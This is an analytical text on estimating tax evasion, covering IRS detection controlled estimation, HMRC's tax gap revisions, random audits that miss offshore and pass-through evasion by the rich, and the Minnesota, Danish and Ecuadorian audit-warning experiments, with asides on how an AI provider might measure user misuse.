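The IRS generally requires an examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the type of income in question. This low minimum is fairly reasonable because violations are very common in the area that matters most, income from sole proprietorships (unincorporated businesses with one owner). In audits for 2014 and 2015, about 65% of people with such income had underreported it, according to GAO. If one examiner found violations in 65% of these returns and another in half as many, 15 returns each would nearly be enough to tell the two examiners apart. AI misuse is probably much rarer. If one reviewer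 found violations in 0.3% of accounts and another in 0.15%, each would have to examine about 8,000 accounts for the difference to be equally clear.

After consulting academics at the University of Westminster, HMRC tried the method on its own random audits but had too few cases per caseworker to build a reliable model. Of its 330 company audits, at most 22 auditors could have handled 15 or more each. HMRC also considered borrowing the multipliers the IRS had obtained with this method, but they applied to groups of American taxpayers that had no British equivalent.

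### The American equations

Feinstein first applied the method to older IRS audits and got estimates of undetected income comparable to those the IRS was deriving from the 1976 study. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two methods make quite different assumptions. The IRS began using the method in its tax gap estimates for 2001, after hiring Feinstein and the economist Brian Erard to extend it to separate sources of income. It initially reduced the results to four multipliers, ranging from about 2.0 to 4.2, but now estimates undetected income for each return.

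The model has three equations, which the IRS sets out in its 2024 report on how underreporting varies with income. They estimate whether a taxpayer hid any income of a given type, how much they hid, and what share the examiner found. In slightly simplified notation:

violation score: *V* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *ε*₁, and the taxpayer hid income if *V* is above 0

amount hidden: ln(*Y*) = *β*₂*x*₂ + *ε*₂

detection score: *S* = *β*₃*x*₃ + *ε*₃, and the share found, *D*, equals *S* but cannot go below 0 or above 1

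amount found: *A* = *D* × *Y*

Each *x* is a list of characteristics, each *β* is a list of weights that the model estimates from the audits, and each *ε* is a random term for everything the characteristics leave out. The IRS sees only *A* and the characteristics, so it has to infer *Y* and *D* from patterns across thousands of audits.

The equation for *V* is a probit model, which converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. If a return's characteristics give it a score of 0.5 before the random term is added, the probability that the taxpayer hid income is about 69%, compared with 50% for a score of 0.

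The equation for *Y* assumes that hidden amounts follow a log-normal distribution, in which most amounts are modest and a few are very large. The average depends heavily on how widely the amounts vary. Suppose the median hidden amount is $8,100. The average is then about $13,400 if the standard deviation of ln(*Y*) is 1, and about $25,000 if it is 1.5. The IRS therefore warns that its model may substantially underestimate what high-income taxpayers hide if hidden amounts or detection rates vary more among them than the model allows for.

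The detection equation compares examiners. Its characteristics include the examiner's type and experience, and a separate indicator for each examiner who has done enough audits. The indicator equals 1 for returns that this examiner audited and 0 for all others, so its weight measures how much more or less the examiner finds than the rest of the model would predict. If *D* is 0.5 for an audit that found $4,000, the model estimates that the taxpayer hid $8,000.

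Setting the upper limit of *D* at 1 assumes that the most successful audits found everything. If they found only 60%, the data would look much the same, but every estimate of a hidden amount would be too low, as in the example of auditors A and B.

The IRS uses a two-stage version when a taxpayer has left a source of income off the return completely. A second probit estimates the chance that the examiner discovers the source, and the model then estimates how much of the income the examiner found. For wages, interest and other income that third parties report, the model also accounts for whether the return matched those reports. When it did, there are too few cases to estimate partial detection, so the model assumes that an examiner who found any of the missing income found all of it.

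Data are scarce elsewhere too. For the 2014–2016 estimates, the IRS pooled audits from 2011 to 2015, and even then it could estimate separate detection equations only for sole proprietors and farmers. Capital gains, rents, partnership income and several other types of income share one equation. By using a shared equation, the IRS assumes that an examiner who is good at finding hidden rent is about equally good at finding hidden partnership income. That is doubtful, because partnerships can be far more complicated.

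Once it has estimated the weights, the IRS uses them to judge returns on which the examiner found nothing. If *p* is the probability that the taxpayer hid income and *d* is the chance that this examiner would have noticed, then:

probability that a clean return hides a violation = *p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

For auditor B in the earlier example, the method uses *p* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.5. A return that B passed therefore has a 0.06 / 0.94 = 6.4% chance of containing a violation. If the true values are 0.2 and 0.3, the chance is 14.9%.

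The IRS uses a simulation, because multiplying each probability by the predicted amount would make nearly every taxpayer appear to be hiding a little of every type of income. For each return and each type of income, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the probability of undetected income, the return receives the full amount that the model predicts. Otherwise it keeps only what the examiner found, if anything. Applied to the 940 returns that B passed, the simulation would add about 60 violators and bring B's total to A's 120.

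The IRS runs the simulation ten times, calculates the extra tax each time and averages the results. Concentrating the income on a few returns is more realistic, and it also affects the total because American tax rates rise with income. An extra $50,000 on one return usually produces more tax than an extra $50 on each of a thousand similar returns.

The method can't estimate some kinds of income. The audits include too few people with tips, for example, so the IRS assumes that workers hide tips at the same rate that examiners find sole proprietors hiding business income. It therefore estimates unreported tips by multiplying reported tips by about 0.55.

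### How much the correction adds

Detection controlled estimation is the correction that nearly doubled individuals' estimated underreporting for 2014 to 2016, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. (A sentence in the IRS's 2024 report attaches these figures to the wrong labels, but GAO and the IRS's own 2022 tables agree that $278 billion is the corrected one.) The size of the correction varies greatly between types of income, as figures from the IRS show:

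| Source of underreported tax | Found by examiners ($ billion) | After correction ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietors' income | 34 | 80 | 2.3 |
| Partnerships, certain corporations, estates and trusts | 6 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Rents and royalties | 6 | 21 | 3.3 |
| Capital gains | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Wages, salaries and tips | 3 | 7 | 2.7 |
| Tax credits | 38 | 42 | 1.1 |

(The IRS calculated the ratios from unrounded amounts.) Examiners appear to catch most wrongly claimed credits but less than a quarter of the missing tax on capital gains, so ranking problems by what examiners find would be badly misleading. Wrongly claimed credits account for slightly more missing tax than sole proprietors do before the correction, but only about half as much after it.

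The correction also changes who appears to underpay. In the IRS's figures, which here include self-employment tax, people with true incomes below $50,000 account for 29% of the underreporting that examiners found, but only 21% of the corrected total. Most of their income is wages, which are hard to hide. An AI provider that published only the misuse its reviewers confirmed would probably also overstate the share of crude violations and understate the share of well-disguised ones.

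The IRS doesn't use the correction consistently. Its estimates of improper Earned Income Tax Credit payments assume that examiners detect all misreported income, but its tax gap estimates for the same credit allow for income that examiners missed, which raises them from $24 billion to $28 billion. The two series differ in other ways too, but anyone comparing them could easily mistake the different assumptions for a difference in how taxpayers behave.

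### GAO's objections

GAO's complaint that the IRS had not studied why its examiners miss so much also applies to the correction. IRS research officials told GAO that they did not know whether the correction was too high or too low. It would be too low if all examiners miss certain kinds of evasion, and too high if some examiners' findings are wrong and the model scales up other examiners' findings to match.

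GAO also found that the IRS was not using the result. The research division did not tell the audit division where its examiners seemed to be missing income, and audit officials were unfamiliar with the method. If the model is right that examiners find less than half of sole proprietors' missing tax, better training could bring in a great deal of money. Comparing the model's results with what experienced examiners know about their cases might also have revealed the causes of any errors in it.

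The IRS responded that a direct test is difficult because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. GAO suggested easier checks, such as whether the estimated misses depend on an examiner's experience or pay grade, and whether they are stable from year to year. These checks could expose a bad model, though they would not establish how much the best examiners miss. For instance, if an examiner's estimated ability varied widely from year to year, the model would probably be measuring luck.

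The IRS's shrinking samples are making the problem worse, because fewer examiners will audit at least 15 returns with the same type of income. Officials said they might make up the shortfall with older random audits or with targeted ones. Older audits are useful only if detection has not changed since. Targeted audits make it harder to compare examiners fairly, because the caseloads depend on which taxpayers looked suspicious.

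The IRS accepted GAO's recommendation to investigate. According to GAO's follow-up, by July 2025 the IRS was working with an outside group on a new way to estimate undetected noncompliance and had shown the research to its panel of technical experts. It planned to use the new method in a tax gap publication due in summer 2026. The 2014–2016 estimates and the projections from them still depend on the old method.

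### When detection and behaviour change together

A constant error in the multiplier distorts a trend less than it distorts a single estimate. If auditors find 50% of understated tax every year and the agency wrongly believes they find 70%, its estimates will all be too low, but the percentage changes from year to year will be correct. The trend will be wrong if the share auditors find changes while the agency still assumes 70%.

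Britain's small companies are the clearest example. Between 2018-19 and 2022-23, the share caught understating their corporation tax rose from 20% to 55%, and the estimated gap rose from 24.3% to 44.8% of the tax these companies owed. HMRC believes it has identified noncompliance more completely since it changed its checks in 2019-20. It says the effects of better measurement and changed behaviour "cannot be robustly separated using current data".

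HMRC's measurement explanation could in principle account for the whole increase, but only if at least 55% of small companies were already understating their tax in 2018-19 and HMRC's auditors missed or failed to record nearly two-thirds of them. The earlier audits would also have captured only about 40% as much understated tax, relative to what companies paid, as the later ones did, so HMRC's multiplier for undetected tax in those years should have been roughly two and a half times as large. If measurement explains little of the increase, compliance among small companies fell sharply.

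HMRC's 2020 paper describes its multipliers as constant from year to year, but a constant multiplier can't correct for changes in how much auditors find. Suppose small companies understate their tax by £10 billion in each of two years, and auditors find 50% of it in the first year and 73% in the second. With a multiplier of 1.376 in both years, the estimate rises about 45%, from £6.9 billion to £10 billion, only because the auditors improved.

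HMRC's director-general for policy has said that some of the apparent increase reflects better measurement rather than a real decline in compliance. TaxWatch describes this remark as an attempt to play down the rising tax gap. HMRC has also published an indicative range for how much higher the earlier estimates might be, which it calculated by applying recent levels of noncompliance to earlier years. The range is a useful guide to the size of the revision, but it can't show that behaviour stayed the same, because the calculation assumes it did.

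Neidle argues that the new methods can explain only part of the rise, because the gap kept growing after 2019-20. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because HMRC averages its results over several years, which could spread a single jump across them. The gap was 34.6% in 2019-20, about 39% the next year, then 42.4% and 44.8%. Each rise was smaller than the one before, which is something like the pattern averaging would produce. If the averages cover three years, a jump in 2019-20 should be fully reflected in the figures by 2021-22, which leaves the last rise of about two points unexplained. But with 330 audits a year, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

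Other evidence fits a real deterioration better. About three-quarters of the incorrect company returns involved more than £1,000 of extra tax. These companies made up roughly 41% of all small companies, about twice the share that HMRC had caught with an error of any size four years earlier, so more careful recording of trivial slips cannot be the main explanation. Neidle reports a similar rise among sole traders. Among individuals not in business, the share under-declaring by more than £1,000 stayed broadly flat, which counts against a general decline in honesty after the pandemic. Small businesses probably did become less compliant, but this evidence does not show by how much.

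HMRC could have avoided much of the confusion by using both the old and new procedures for a year, on the same companies or on two random halves of the sample. The difference between the results would have shown how much the new procedures added. HMRC now plans to revise the earlier figures, possibly in its 2027 edition, and Neidle wants it to go back over past random audits. Reopening a case from 2018-19 is harder than checking it properly at the time, because the records may be gone and the files contain only what the auditor thought to write down.

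An AI provider will run into this problem more often than HMRC, since it can replace a classifier in weeks. If it has kept its logs, it also has a better remedy: it can run the new classifier on the old sample. Suppose the old classifier found 20 violators in last year's random sample of 10,000 accounts, and the new one finds 50 in this year's sample and 40 in last year's. The better classifier explains the rise from 20 to 40, which leaves only the rise from 40 to 50. That 25% increase may reflect more misuse, though it could also be chance in samples of this size. It would understate any growth in misuse if violators had become better at disguising themselves in the meantime.

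## Evasion that random audits do not reach

Detection controlled estimation assumes that the most successful auditors find everything. But there is good evidence that hardly any auditor found the most important kinds of evasion by the richest Americans. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) compared the IRS's random audits with information that later emerged from other sources. It found that the audits almost never caught hidden foreign accounts and seldom caught under-reported income from businesses the taxpayers owned.

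### What the audits found at the top

The comparison uses 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1% by reported income. Auditors found that taxpayers had left out 4.0% of their true income, before any correction for income the auditors missed. This uncorrected rate was 4% to 5% for most income groups but only 0.6% for the top 0.01%.

The IRS's targeted audits suggest that the random audits missed much of the evasion by the top 0.01%. Between 2007 and 2013, the agency audited about 17% of this group each year, and its auditors recommended an extra $967 million a year in tax. Even if everyone else in the group owed nothing more, the group had evaded at least 1.2% of its tax, while the random audits put the figure below 0.05%.

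Random audits of such a small group can miss a few huge cases by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference between the two figures may not be statistically significant. But 1.2% is a minimum. If the targeted audits found half of the group's evasion, which is a generous assumption, the random audits should have found about 2.4%, and chance is very unlikely to explain a shortfall that large.

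### Hidden accounts abroad

In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on secret foreign accounts. It took legal action against foreign banks, which turned over customer records, and in 2009 it started a disclosure programme that let account holders come forward and pay penalties without facing prosecution. The researchers used the crackdown to draw up two lists of people who had probably been evading tax: 50,020 who joined the disclosure programme, and 31,752 who reported an account in a tax haven for the first time between 2009 and 2011.

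The IRS had randomly audited some of these people before they came forward. Auditors specifically checked whether the taxpayer had declared any foreign accounts in 98 audits of people who later joined the disclosure programme, and flagged a problem in fewer than five. They made the same check in 41 audits of people on the other list, and again flagged fewer than five. The auditors therefore found a problem in at most about 4% of the first group of audits and 10% of the second.

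These samples are small, and they somewhat exaggerate the audits' failure. Anyone an auditor had already caught would have had nothing left to disclose, and so would be missing from the lists. A second comparison avoids this problem. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appear on at least one list, far more than the share of high earners whom random audits found with an undeclared account. The lists include only people who came forward, so the true share of the top 0.01% with undeclared accounts was even higher.

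An AI provider could run a similar test if the police or another company exposed a group of accounts, but its reviewers would probably have examined very few of them before. If the provider had reviewed 10,000 random accounts out of 100 million, and the police exposed 5,000, the expected overlap would be half an account. The IRS had a usable overlap partly because it samples rich people heavily. A provider would do better to put the old logs of the exposed accounts through its normal review and see how many passed.

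### Businesses the auditors did not open

The other blind spot is the pass-through business, which pays no corporate income tax because its profits count as the owners' income. These businesses are either partnerships or S corporations, a type of company usually owned by one person or a few. Owners can understate this income by leaving it off their own returns or by having the business understate its profits. In the second case, an auditor who looks only at the owner's return will see that it matches the business's figures, even though those figures are false.

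Auditors rarely examined pass-through businesses themselves. They found under-reporting through an audit of the business for only 3.8% of taxpayers with pass-through income. Overall, they found that 4.6% of pass-through income was unreported, compared with 37% of sole proprietors' income, which they examined directly. The lack of business audits matters most for the highest-income taxpayers, who receive up to 45% of their reported income through these businesses.

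The best evidence on what the auditors missed comes from an IRS programme that audited 4,515 S corporations at random for 2003 and 2004. These businesses had under-reported 19.5% of their net income, but the rate was only about 5% for large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1%. Large firms with rich owners may under-report less, or auditors may have missed more of their under-reporting because a retail chain is much harder to audit than a dentist's practice.

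Data on two tax schemes help test whether random audits miss evasion by the very rich. In one scheme, business owners deduct payments for "insurance" to an offshore company that they also own. In the other, investors give up development rights on land and claim an inflated deduction for the gift. The IRS required participants to identify themselves, and participation rose steeply with income. The insurance scheme was most common among very rich owners of large S corporations, the same group in which random audits had found little evasion. These data don't show how much income participants hid, and not every participant broke the law, but they make the low audit figure hard to accept.

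Evasion through partnerships may be even harder to measure. The IRS last ran a random audit programme for partnerships in 1982, when it found that 26% of income was under-reported. Some partnerships now own one another in chains.

### How much this adds, and how the answer changed

Estimating the missing amount requires many assumptions. For foreign accounts, the researchers' central estimate starts with the $1,058 billion that Americans held in tax havens in 2007. It assumes that 95% of this wealth was hidden and earned a taxable return of 6%, which gives $60 billion of unreported income. Less extreme assumptions lower this to about $29 billion, and more extreme ones raise it to $165 billion. For pass-through businesses, the central estimate assumes that owners at every income level under-report 20% of business profits, which gives about $130 billion, more than twice the offshore amount.

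The headline result has moved a good deal between versions of the paper. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) estimated in the first version that unreported income rose from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the population to 21% in the top 1%. In the next, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2023) put it at about 10% in the bottom 90% and 16% in the top 1%. The 2025 version replaces the single estimate with three scenarios:

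| Version | Unreported share of top 1%'s true income | Part due to offshore and pass-through evasion that audits missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21% | 6 points |
| 2023 | 16% | 6 points |
| 2025, low | 14.1% | 1.7 points |
| 2025, central | 17.1% | 4.7 points |
| 2025, high | 21.8% | 9.4 points |

(The 2025 figures in the last column are the differences from the 12.4% that the researchers estimate without this evasion.)

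The five-point drop in 2023 came from the correction for ordinary missed income. The part based on evidence about foreign accounts and businesses stayed at six points. In 2021 the researchers multiplied the amounts auditors found on individual returns, by as much as 3.4 for the hard-to-check income of business owners and high earners. In 2023 they used a newer and lower IRS-style total, 10.7% of all income instead of about 14%, and spread the missed part in proportion to each income group's share of each type of income.

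The 2025 paper's conclusion still repeats the 2023 figures, including the statement that sophisticated evasion accounts for "at least 6 percentage points", even though the 2025 paper's own low and central scenarios are below that. The finding that this evasion is concentrated at the top is more reliable. Without the correction for ordinary missed income, adding offshore and pass-through evasion raises the top 1%'s share of all unreported income from 11% to between 21% and 44%.

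The later versions also make a narrower claim about random audits, attributing the failure to the procedures the IRS used from 2006 to 2013 rather than to random selection itself. Random selection would have worked if the auditors had been able to see foreign bank records and had examined the businesses' books.

### Why the rich would pay to hide

The researchers explain the pattern by extending a standard economic model of tax evasion, in which a person weighs the tax saved against the risk of being caught. The 2023 version sets it out in full. A person with true income *y* decides how much income to hide, *e*, and whether to buy a way of concealing it at a fixed cost *κ*. The tax rate is *τ*, and anyone caught pays the evaded tax plus a penalty of *θ* times that tax. The person chooses whatever gives the highest value of:

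(1 − *p*) × *u*((1 − *τ*)*y* + *τe* − *κa*) + *p* × *u*((1 − *τ*)*y* − *τθe* − *κa*)

Here *a* is 1 if the person buys concealment and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the satisfaction the person gets from the money left over. The first half of the formula applies if the person is not caught, and the second half applies if they are. The chance of being caught, *p*, is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor finds the hidden income, which concealment lowers.

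Suppose that the tax rate is 40%, the penalty is half the evaded tax, and 10% of people are audited each year. An auditor finds openly hidden income 80% of the time and concealed income 5% of the time, so the chance of being caught is 8% without concealment and 0.5% with it. Concealment costs $20,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both people below hide a tenth of their income whatever happens and care only about the average result:

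| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True income | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Hidden income | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Tax and penalty if caught | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected cost without concealment | $2,400 | $48,000 |
| Expected cost with concealment | $150 | $3,000 |
| Expected saving from concealment | $2,250 | $45,000 |
| Pays $20,000 for concealment? | No | Yes |
| Average amount a random audit finds | $40,000 | $50,000 |
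| Share of income that appears hidden | 8% | 0.5% |

Anna and Ben hide the same share of their income, but random audits make Ben look 16 times as honest.

Suppose Carla hides $300,000. Concealment would save her an expected $13,500, so she doesn't buy it. If the IRS doubles the audit rate to 20%, the expected saving doubles to $27,000 and she buys it. The average amount that a random audit finds on a return like hers then falls from $240,000 to $15,000, although she still hides $300,000. An agency that looked only at its random audits would wrongly conclude that the extra enforcement had greatly reduced evasion.

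The same two results hold in the general model, where the amount hidden isn't fixed. People above some income buy concealment, provided that the share of income they want to hide doesn't fall to zero as they get richer. More frequent audits that concealment can defeat never reduce concealment and may increase it. Other things being equal, the random-audit estimate is therefore most biased where ordinary audits are most frequent, which in the United States was at the top of the income distribution. Audits that can detect concealed income don't have this effect.

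The model is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not measure what concealment costs or show that anyone paid for it because of audits. People also form partnerships for reasons unrelated to evasion. And as the researchers point out, a plumber who takes cash can hide income for almost nothing. Many disguises available to AI users may be more like the plumber's than Ben's. If so, the model gives little reason to expect concealment only among the biggest offenders.

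### The dispute over the size

Gerald Auten, of the US Treasury, and David Splinter, of the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation, argued in May 2021 that the paper's first version had an "inherent upward bias". *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021) says the two critics did not dispute that random audits miss offshore and pass-through evasion. The critics objected mainly to how the paper distributed ordinary missed income.

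An example in the reply helps explain the objection. Suppose a tenth of auditors find all hidden income and the rest find 20% of it. Together they find 28%, so multiplying every finding by about 3.6 gives the right national total. But the right multiplier is 1 for a taxpayer who had a thorough auditor and 5 for everyone else. If two people each hide $100,000 and only one has a thorough auditor, the common multiplier produces an estimate of $357,000 for that person and $71,000 for the other. Auten and Splinter argued that overestimates like the first attribute too much evasion to the top 1%, and proposed smaller multipliers for people with large detected amounts.

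Reck and colleagues answered that the second mistake has the opposite effect, because it leaves some rich evaders too low in the ranking. When they applied graduated multipliers to total income in the audit data, the top 1%'s estimated evasion fell. It stayed about the same or rose when they applied the multipliers separately to each type of income, which they considered closer to the official method. Auten and Splinter also thought 15% was a better guess than 20% for under-reported pass-through profits. Reck and colleagues defended 20% by recalculating the figure from the S corporation audits, which gave about 19%.

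The reply showed fairly convincingly that the direction of the bias was unclear. Its claim that the original estimates were "reasonable and conservative" was less convincing, because its authors lowered the top 1%'s figure from 21% to 16% two years later, when they changed the method that Auten and Splinter had criticised.

The two sides still disagree about how much unreported income belongs to the top 1%. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, put the share at about 18%, while Guyton and colleagues now give a range of 22% to 39%. Reck has since argued, in work with John Iselin summarised in Unassuming Economist's *Misreported Income and the Dynamics of Income Inequality*, that the top 1% plausibly misreport pass-through income at 0.3 to 1.0 times the rate of everyone else. The central scenario in the 2025 paper assumes equal rates, which is the upper end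 of that range. In the wider dispute over top incomes, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, trace three-quarters of the difference between their results and Auten and Splinter's to eight choices of method.

### People who are not on the list

All these estimates are for people who filed tax returns. Nonfilers cannot be selected for a random audit, although the IRS can identify some of them because an employer or bank reported paying them.

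Researchers can easily guess wrong about who nonfilers are. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found in 2020 that high earners were responsible for much of the tax that nonfilers owed. In 2019, Auten and Splinter had assigned 15% of unreported income to nonfilers and assumed that they were poor, according to Guyton and colleagues, who did not study nonfilers themselves.

British companies that trade while claiming to be dormant are slightly easier to measure, because they are on the company register. HMRC could draw a random sample of supposedly dormant companies and check whether money was passing through their bank accounts. It has no comparable list of people who trade without registering.

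Many of those people work in the shadow economy, which is business that people keep off the books. So do some people who file returns, such as a registered builder who does a few jobs for cash. Adding an estimate of the shadow economy to an audit-based tax gap may therefore count the builder's cash twice. Guyton and colleagues had the same problem with pass-through businesses. Before adding their own estimate, they removed 57.6% of the pass-through evasion that the random audits had found, because it came from audits of the businesses themselves.

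### Working down from the whole economy

A top-down estimate does not need a list of taxpayers. Analysts use statistics on the whole economy to calculate how much tax the government should have received, then subtract what it did receive. HMRC and the European Commission both use this method to estimate the gap in value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production.

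Suppose that national statistics show £500 billion of spending on goods and services taxed at 20%. The government should have received £100 billion. If it received £92 billion, the gap is £8 billion, or 8%. This gap includes tax on sales by unregistered traders and on sales that registered shops hid too well for any auditor to find, as long as the statisticians counted the customers' spending. They can often count it because customers usually have no reason to hide what they bought.

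This estimate is sensitive to small errors because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers. If people spent £490 billion instead of the estimated £500 billion, the government should have received £98 billion, and the gap is £6 billion instead of £8 billion. A 2% error in the spending figure has made the gap look a third larger than it is. This is one reason HMRC has to revise its tax gap when it gets newer data on consumer spending. The estimate also doesn't show who failed to pay, or whether they were dishonest, mistaken or bankrupt.

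The gap in corporate tax is harder to estimate. The European Commission published top-down estimates of it in 2025. These start with company profits in the national accounts, the official statistics on a country's income and spending. Those profits differ from taxable profits because tax law has its own rules on depreciation and interest and lets companies deduct losses from earlier years. An error in adjusting for any of these differences becomes an error in the estimated gap. Statisticians also often get their profit figures from companies' own accounts, so sales that a company hides from both its accountants and the tax agency may be missing from both sides of the comparison.

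National accounts can also depend on the audits that a researcher wants to check. The American accounts include an allowance for unreported income. For wages, sole proprietors and partnerships, the government bases this allowance on the IRS's random audits, corrected by detection controlled estimation. In 2013 it was $77 billion for wages and $640 billion for sole proprietors and partnerships. Anyone who compared these accounts with tax returns would largely get the IRS's own estimate back, and might mistake that for confirmation.

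Offshore wealth is a better example of a check. The $1,058 billion in the central scenario is a top-down figure. Zucman had noticed that countries together recorded more securities as liabilities than as assets, and inferred that much of the difference was wealth hidden in tax havens. Economists then used bank deposit statistics to estimate the American share. Later, a US law made foreign banks report their American customers' accounts, and these reports showed about $2 trillion in tax havens in 2015 to 2018.

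Guyton and colleagues consider the two figures consistent, because $1,058 billion growing at 8% a year would have reached about $2 trillion by 2016. This check is fairly loose, because the low scenario's $750 billion would have reached the same total at about 11.5% a year, and the high scenario's $1.5 trillion at about 3%. The crackdown may also have changed how much people kept abroad.

An outside total is a proper check on random audits only if it comes from records that neither the auditors nor the people under audit produced. It must cover the same population, period and rule as the audits, or at least differ from them in ways researchers can measure. Its error must be small compared with the gap, and it must still include violations after people have hidden them better or moved them elsewhere. Reports from fraud victims, for example, come from outside any AI provider and still include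 a scammer who has switched to another service, but victims usually can't tell whether the scammer used AI.

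## How taxpayers respond to audits and to warnings of audits

If people declare more income after learning that the tax agency will check their returns, at least some of them were probably hiding income before. Several agencies have sent such warnings and let economists study the returns that followed. The results are good evidence of how people behave when they expect a check, but weaker evidence of how much they were hiding, because anyone who thinks the check will miss their hidden income has little reason to declare it.

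### The standard model of evasion

Most of this research starts from a model that the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. Guyton and colleagues later extended it to explain why the rich would pay for concealment.

Suppose an electrician has $10,000 of cash income and pays tax at 30%. If she hides the income and the agency never finds out, she saves $3,000. If the agency does find out, she pays the $3,000 plus a penalty of half that amount, which leaves her $1,500 worse off than if she had declared the income. If *p* is the chance that the agency finds it, her expected gain from hiding it is:

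(1 − *p*) × $3,000 − *p* × $1,500 = $3,000 − $4,500 × *p*

| Situation | Chance of an audit | Chance that an audit finds the income | *p* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | $2,978 |
| After a letter promising an audit | 100% | 50% | 50% | $750 |
| Customer reports the payment to the agency | No audit needed | – | About 100% | −$1,500 |

Hiding the income saves money on average if *p* is below two-thirds. More generally, if the penalty is *θ* times the evaded tax, evasion saves money on average when *p* is below 1 / (1 + *θ*), whatever the tax rate. People who dislike risk will hide less than this rule suggests, but audit rates are so far below two-thirds that the model still predicts a lot of evasion where audits are the only check.

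The letter in this example makes an audit certain, but the audit could miss the income. The electrician might still hide it after reading the letter, so her failure to respond would not show that she was honest.

### Minnesota's letters

In January 1995, Minnesota's Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers. It told them that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and might go back to earlier years if it found irregularities. A control group of about 3,450 people received no letter. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared how much each group's tax changed from 1993 to 1994.

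Among people with incomes below $100,000, who make up 97% of the state's taxpayers, those who received the letter paid an average of $41 more state tax than the control group. The average is weighted because the department had oversampled some groups. The standard error was $24, so the difference could be due to chance. Coleman got a clearer result from the balance people owed at filing, after payments made during the year, which was $51 higher among those who received the letter, with a standard error of $18. This balance fluctuates less than total tax because the earlier payments already reflect most changes in a person's income.

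The effect was larger where people had more opportunity to evade. Business owners and farmers who paid tax in instalments, because no employer withheld it, paid $186 (almost 10%) more than similar people in the control group. For everyone else with income below $100,000, the difference was $36. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod interpret the increase as a sign that people had been underpaying.

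People with incomes above $100,000 seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) says that this group's reported income "fell sharply" relative to the control group. There is decent evidence of a fall but very poor evidence of its size. Coleman's average difference in state tax was −$288 with a standard error of $2,482, which is compatible with a change of several thousand dollars either way. The fall shows up only in a test that ranks people by how much their tax changed and ignores the amounts, which prevents a few enormous changes from dominating the result. Some high earners also became more forthcoming. Of those who received the letter, 21% reported additions to their income, such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13% of the control group.

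Joel Slemrod, one of the economists on the project, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders* (2001) that high earners treated the audit as a negotiation. Someone who knows an audit is coming may report a low figure and expect to settle for more later. This is plausible, since a return is effectively final only if the agency doesn't challenge it. But the experiment did not observe any negotiations. The letter may also have prompted people to consult their accountants again, who then found legal deductions. Most high earners already used an accountant, and Slemrod says nobody knows whether the letter changed those conversations.

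The letter also had no detectable effect on people with income from partnerships or small corporations. These owners may have thought that a close look at their personal returns would reveal little, since IRS auditors rarely examined the books of such businesses in later random audits. The experiment can't confirm this explanation. The letter had no detectable effect on people with farm or rental income either.

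The department also tested moral appeals by sending two other letters to about 20,000 people each. One explained what taxes pay for, and the other said that most people pay honestly. Neither raised average tax by a detectable amount. Coleman nevertheless concludes that the second letter had a modest effect, partly because a computer program found a large subgroup that paid $48 more. Slemrod finds no evidence that either letter worked. That seems the safer conclusion, because a program that searches many subgroups will usually find some that appear to respond. Coleman accepts that such estimates would probably shrink if the experiment were repeated.

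### Denmark's audits and letters

A much larger Danish experiment combined warning letters with random audits. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent warning letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. The researchers could therefore measure evasion before any warning, the effect of being audited, and the effect of a letter.

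The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported to the agency, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, and neither affected third-party-reported income. As in the electrician's example, people had little room to hide income that the agency already knew about, so they had little to correct when warned. Third parties report most Danish income, which helps explain why evasion is modest overall even though few people face an audit.

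The Danish letters stated different audit probabilities, and people whose letters gave a higher probability declared more, according to an earlier version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010). Any official letter might make people more careful. Minnesota had tried to check for that by sending 600 people a letter that only listed telephone numbers for tax help. It found no significant effect, but Coleman says the sample was too small to reveal one. The Danish comparison is better evidence that people were responding to the risk itself, because everyone compared had received a letter.

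Employees may still cheat, despite the Danish result. If an employer pays part of someone's wages in cash and doesn't report it, that money is not third-party-reported income, and an auditor may have no record of it.

### Ecuador's companies

Ecuador's experience shows why it's necessary to measure more than how much people add to the line the agency is checking. In 2011 and 2012 the tax agency emailed almost 8,000 companies that had declared less revenue than customers, banks and other outside sources had reported. It asked them to correct their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the returns before and after the notices.

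The comparison is fairly convincing, although this was not a randomised experiment. Companies that received no notice almost never amended their old returns. The year's business was also over, so companies could change what they reported but not how much they sold.

Only 11% to 19% of companies, depending on the round, filed an amended return after the notice. Some of the emails never arrived. The agency could legally prosecute a company for failing to amend only if it had hand-delivered a written notice, which was too expensive, so a company that knew this had little to fear from ignoring the email.

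The first round of notices said only that declared revenue was too low. Later rounds gave the agency's own figure, and this made a large difference:

| | Notice without a figure | Notice with the agency's figure |
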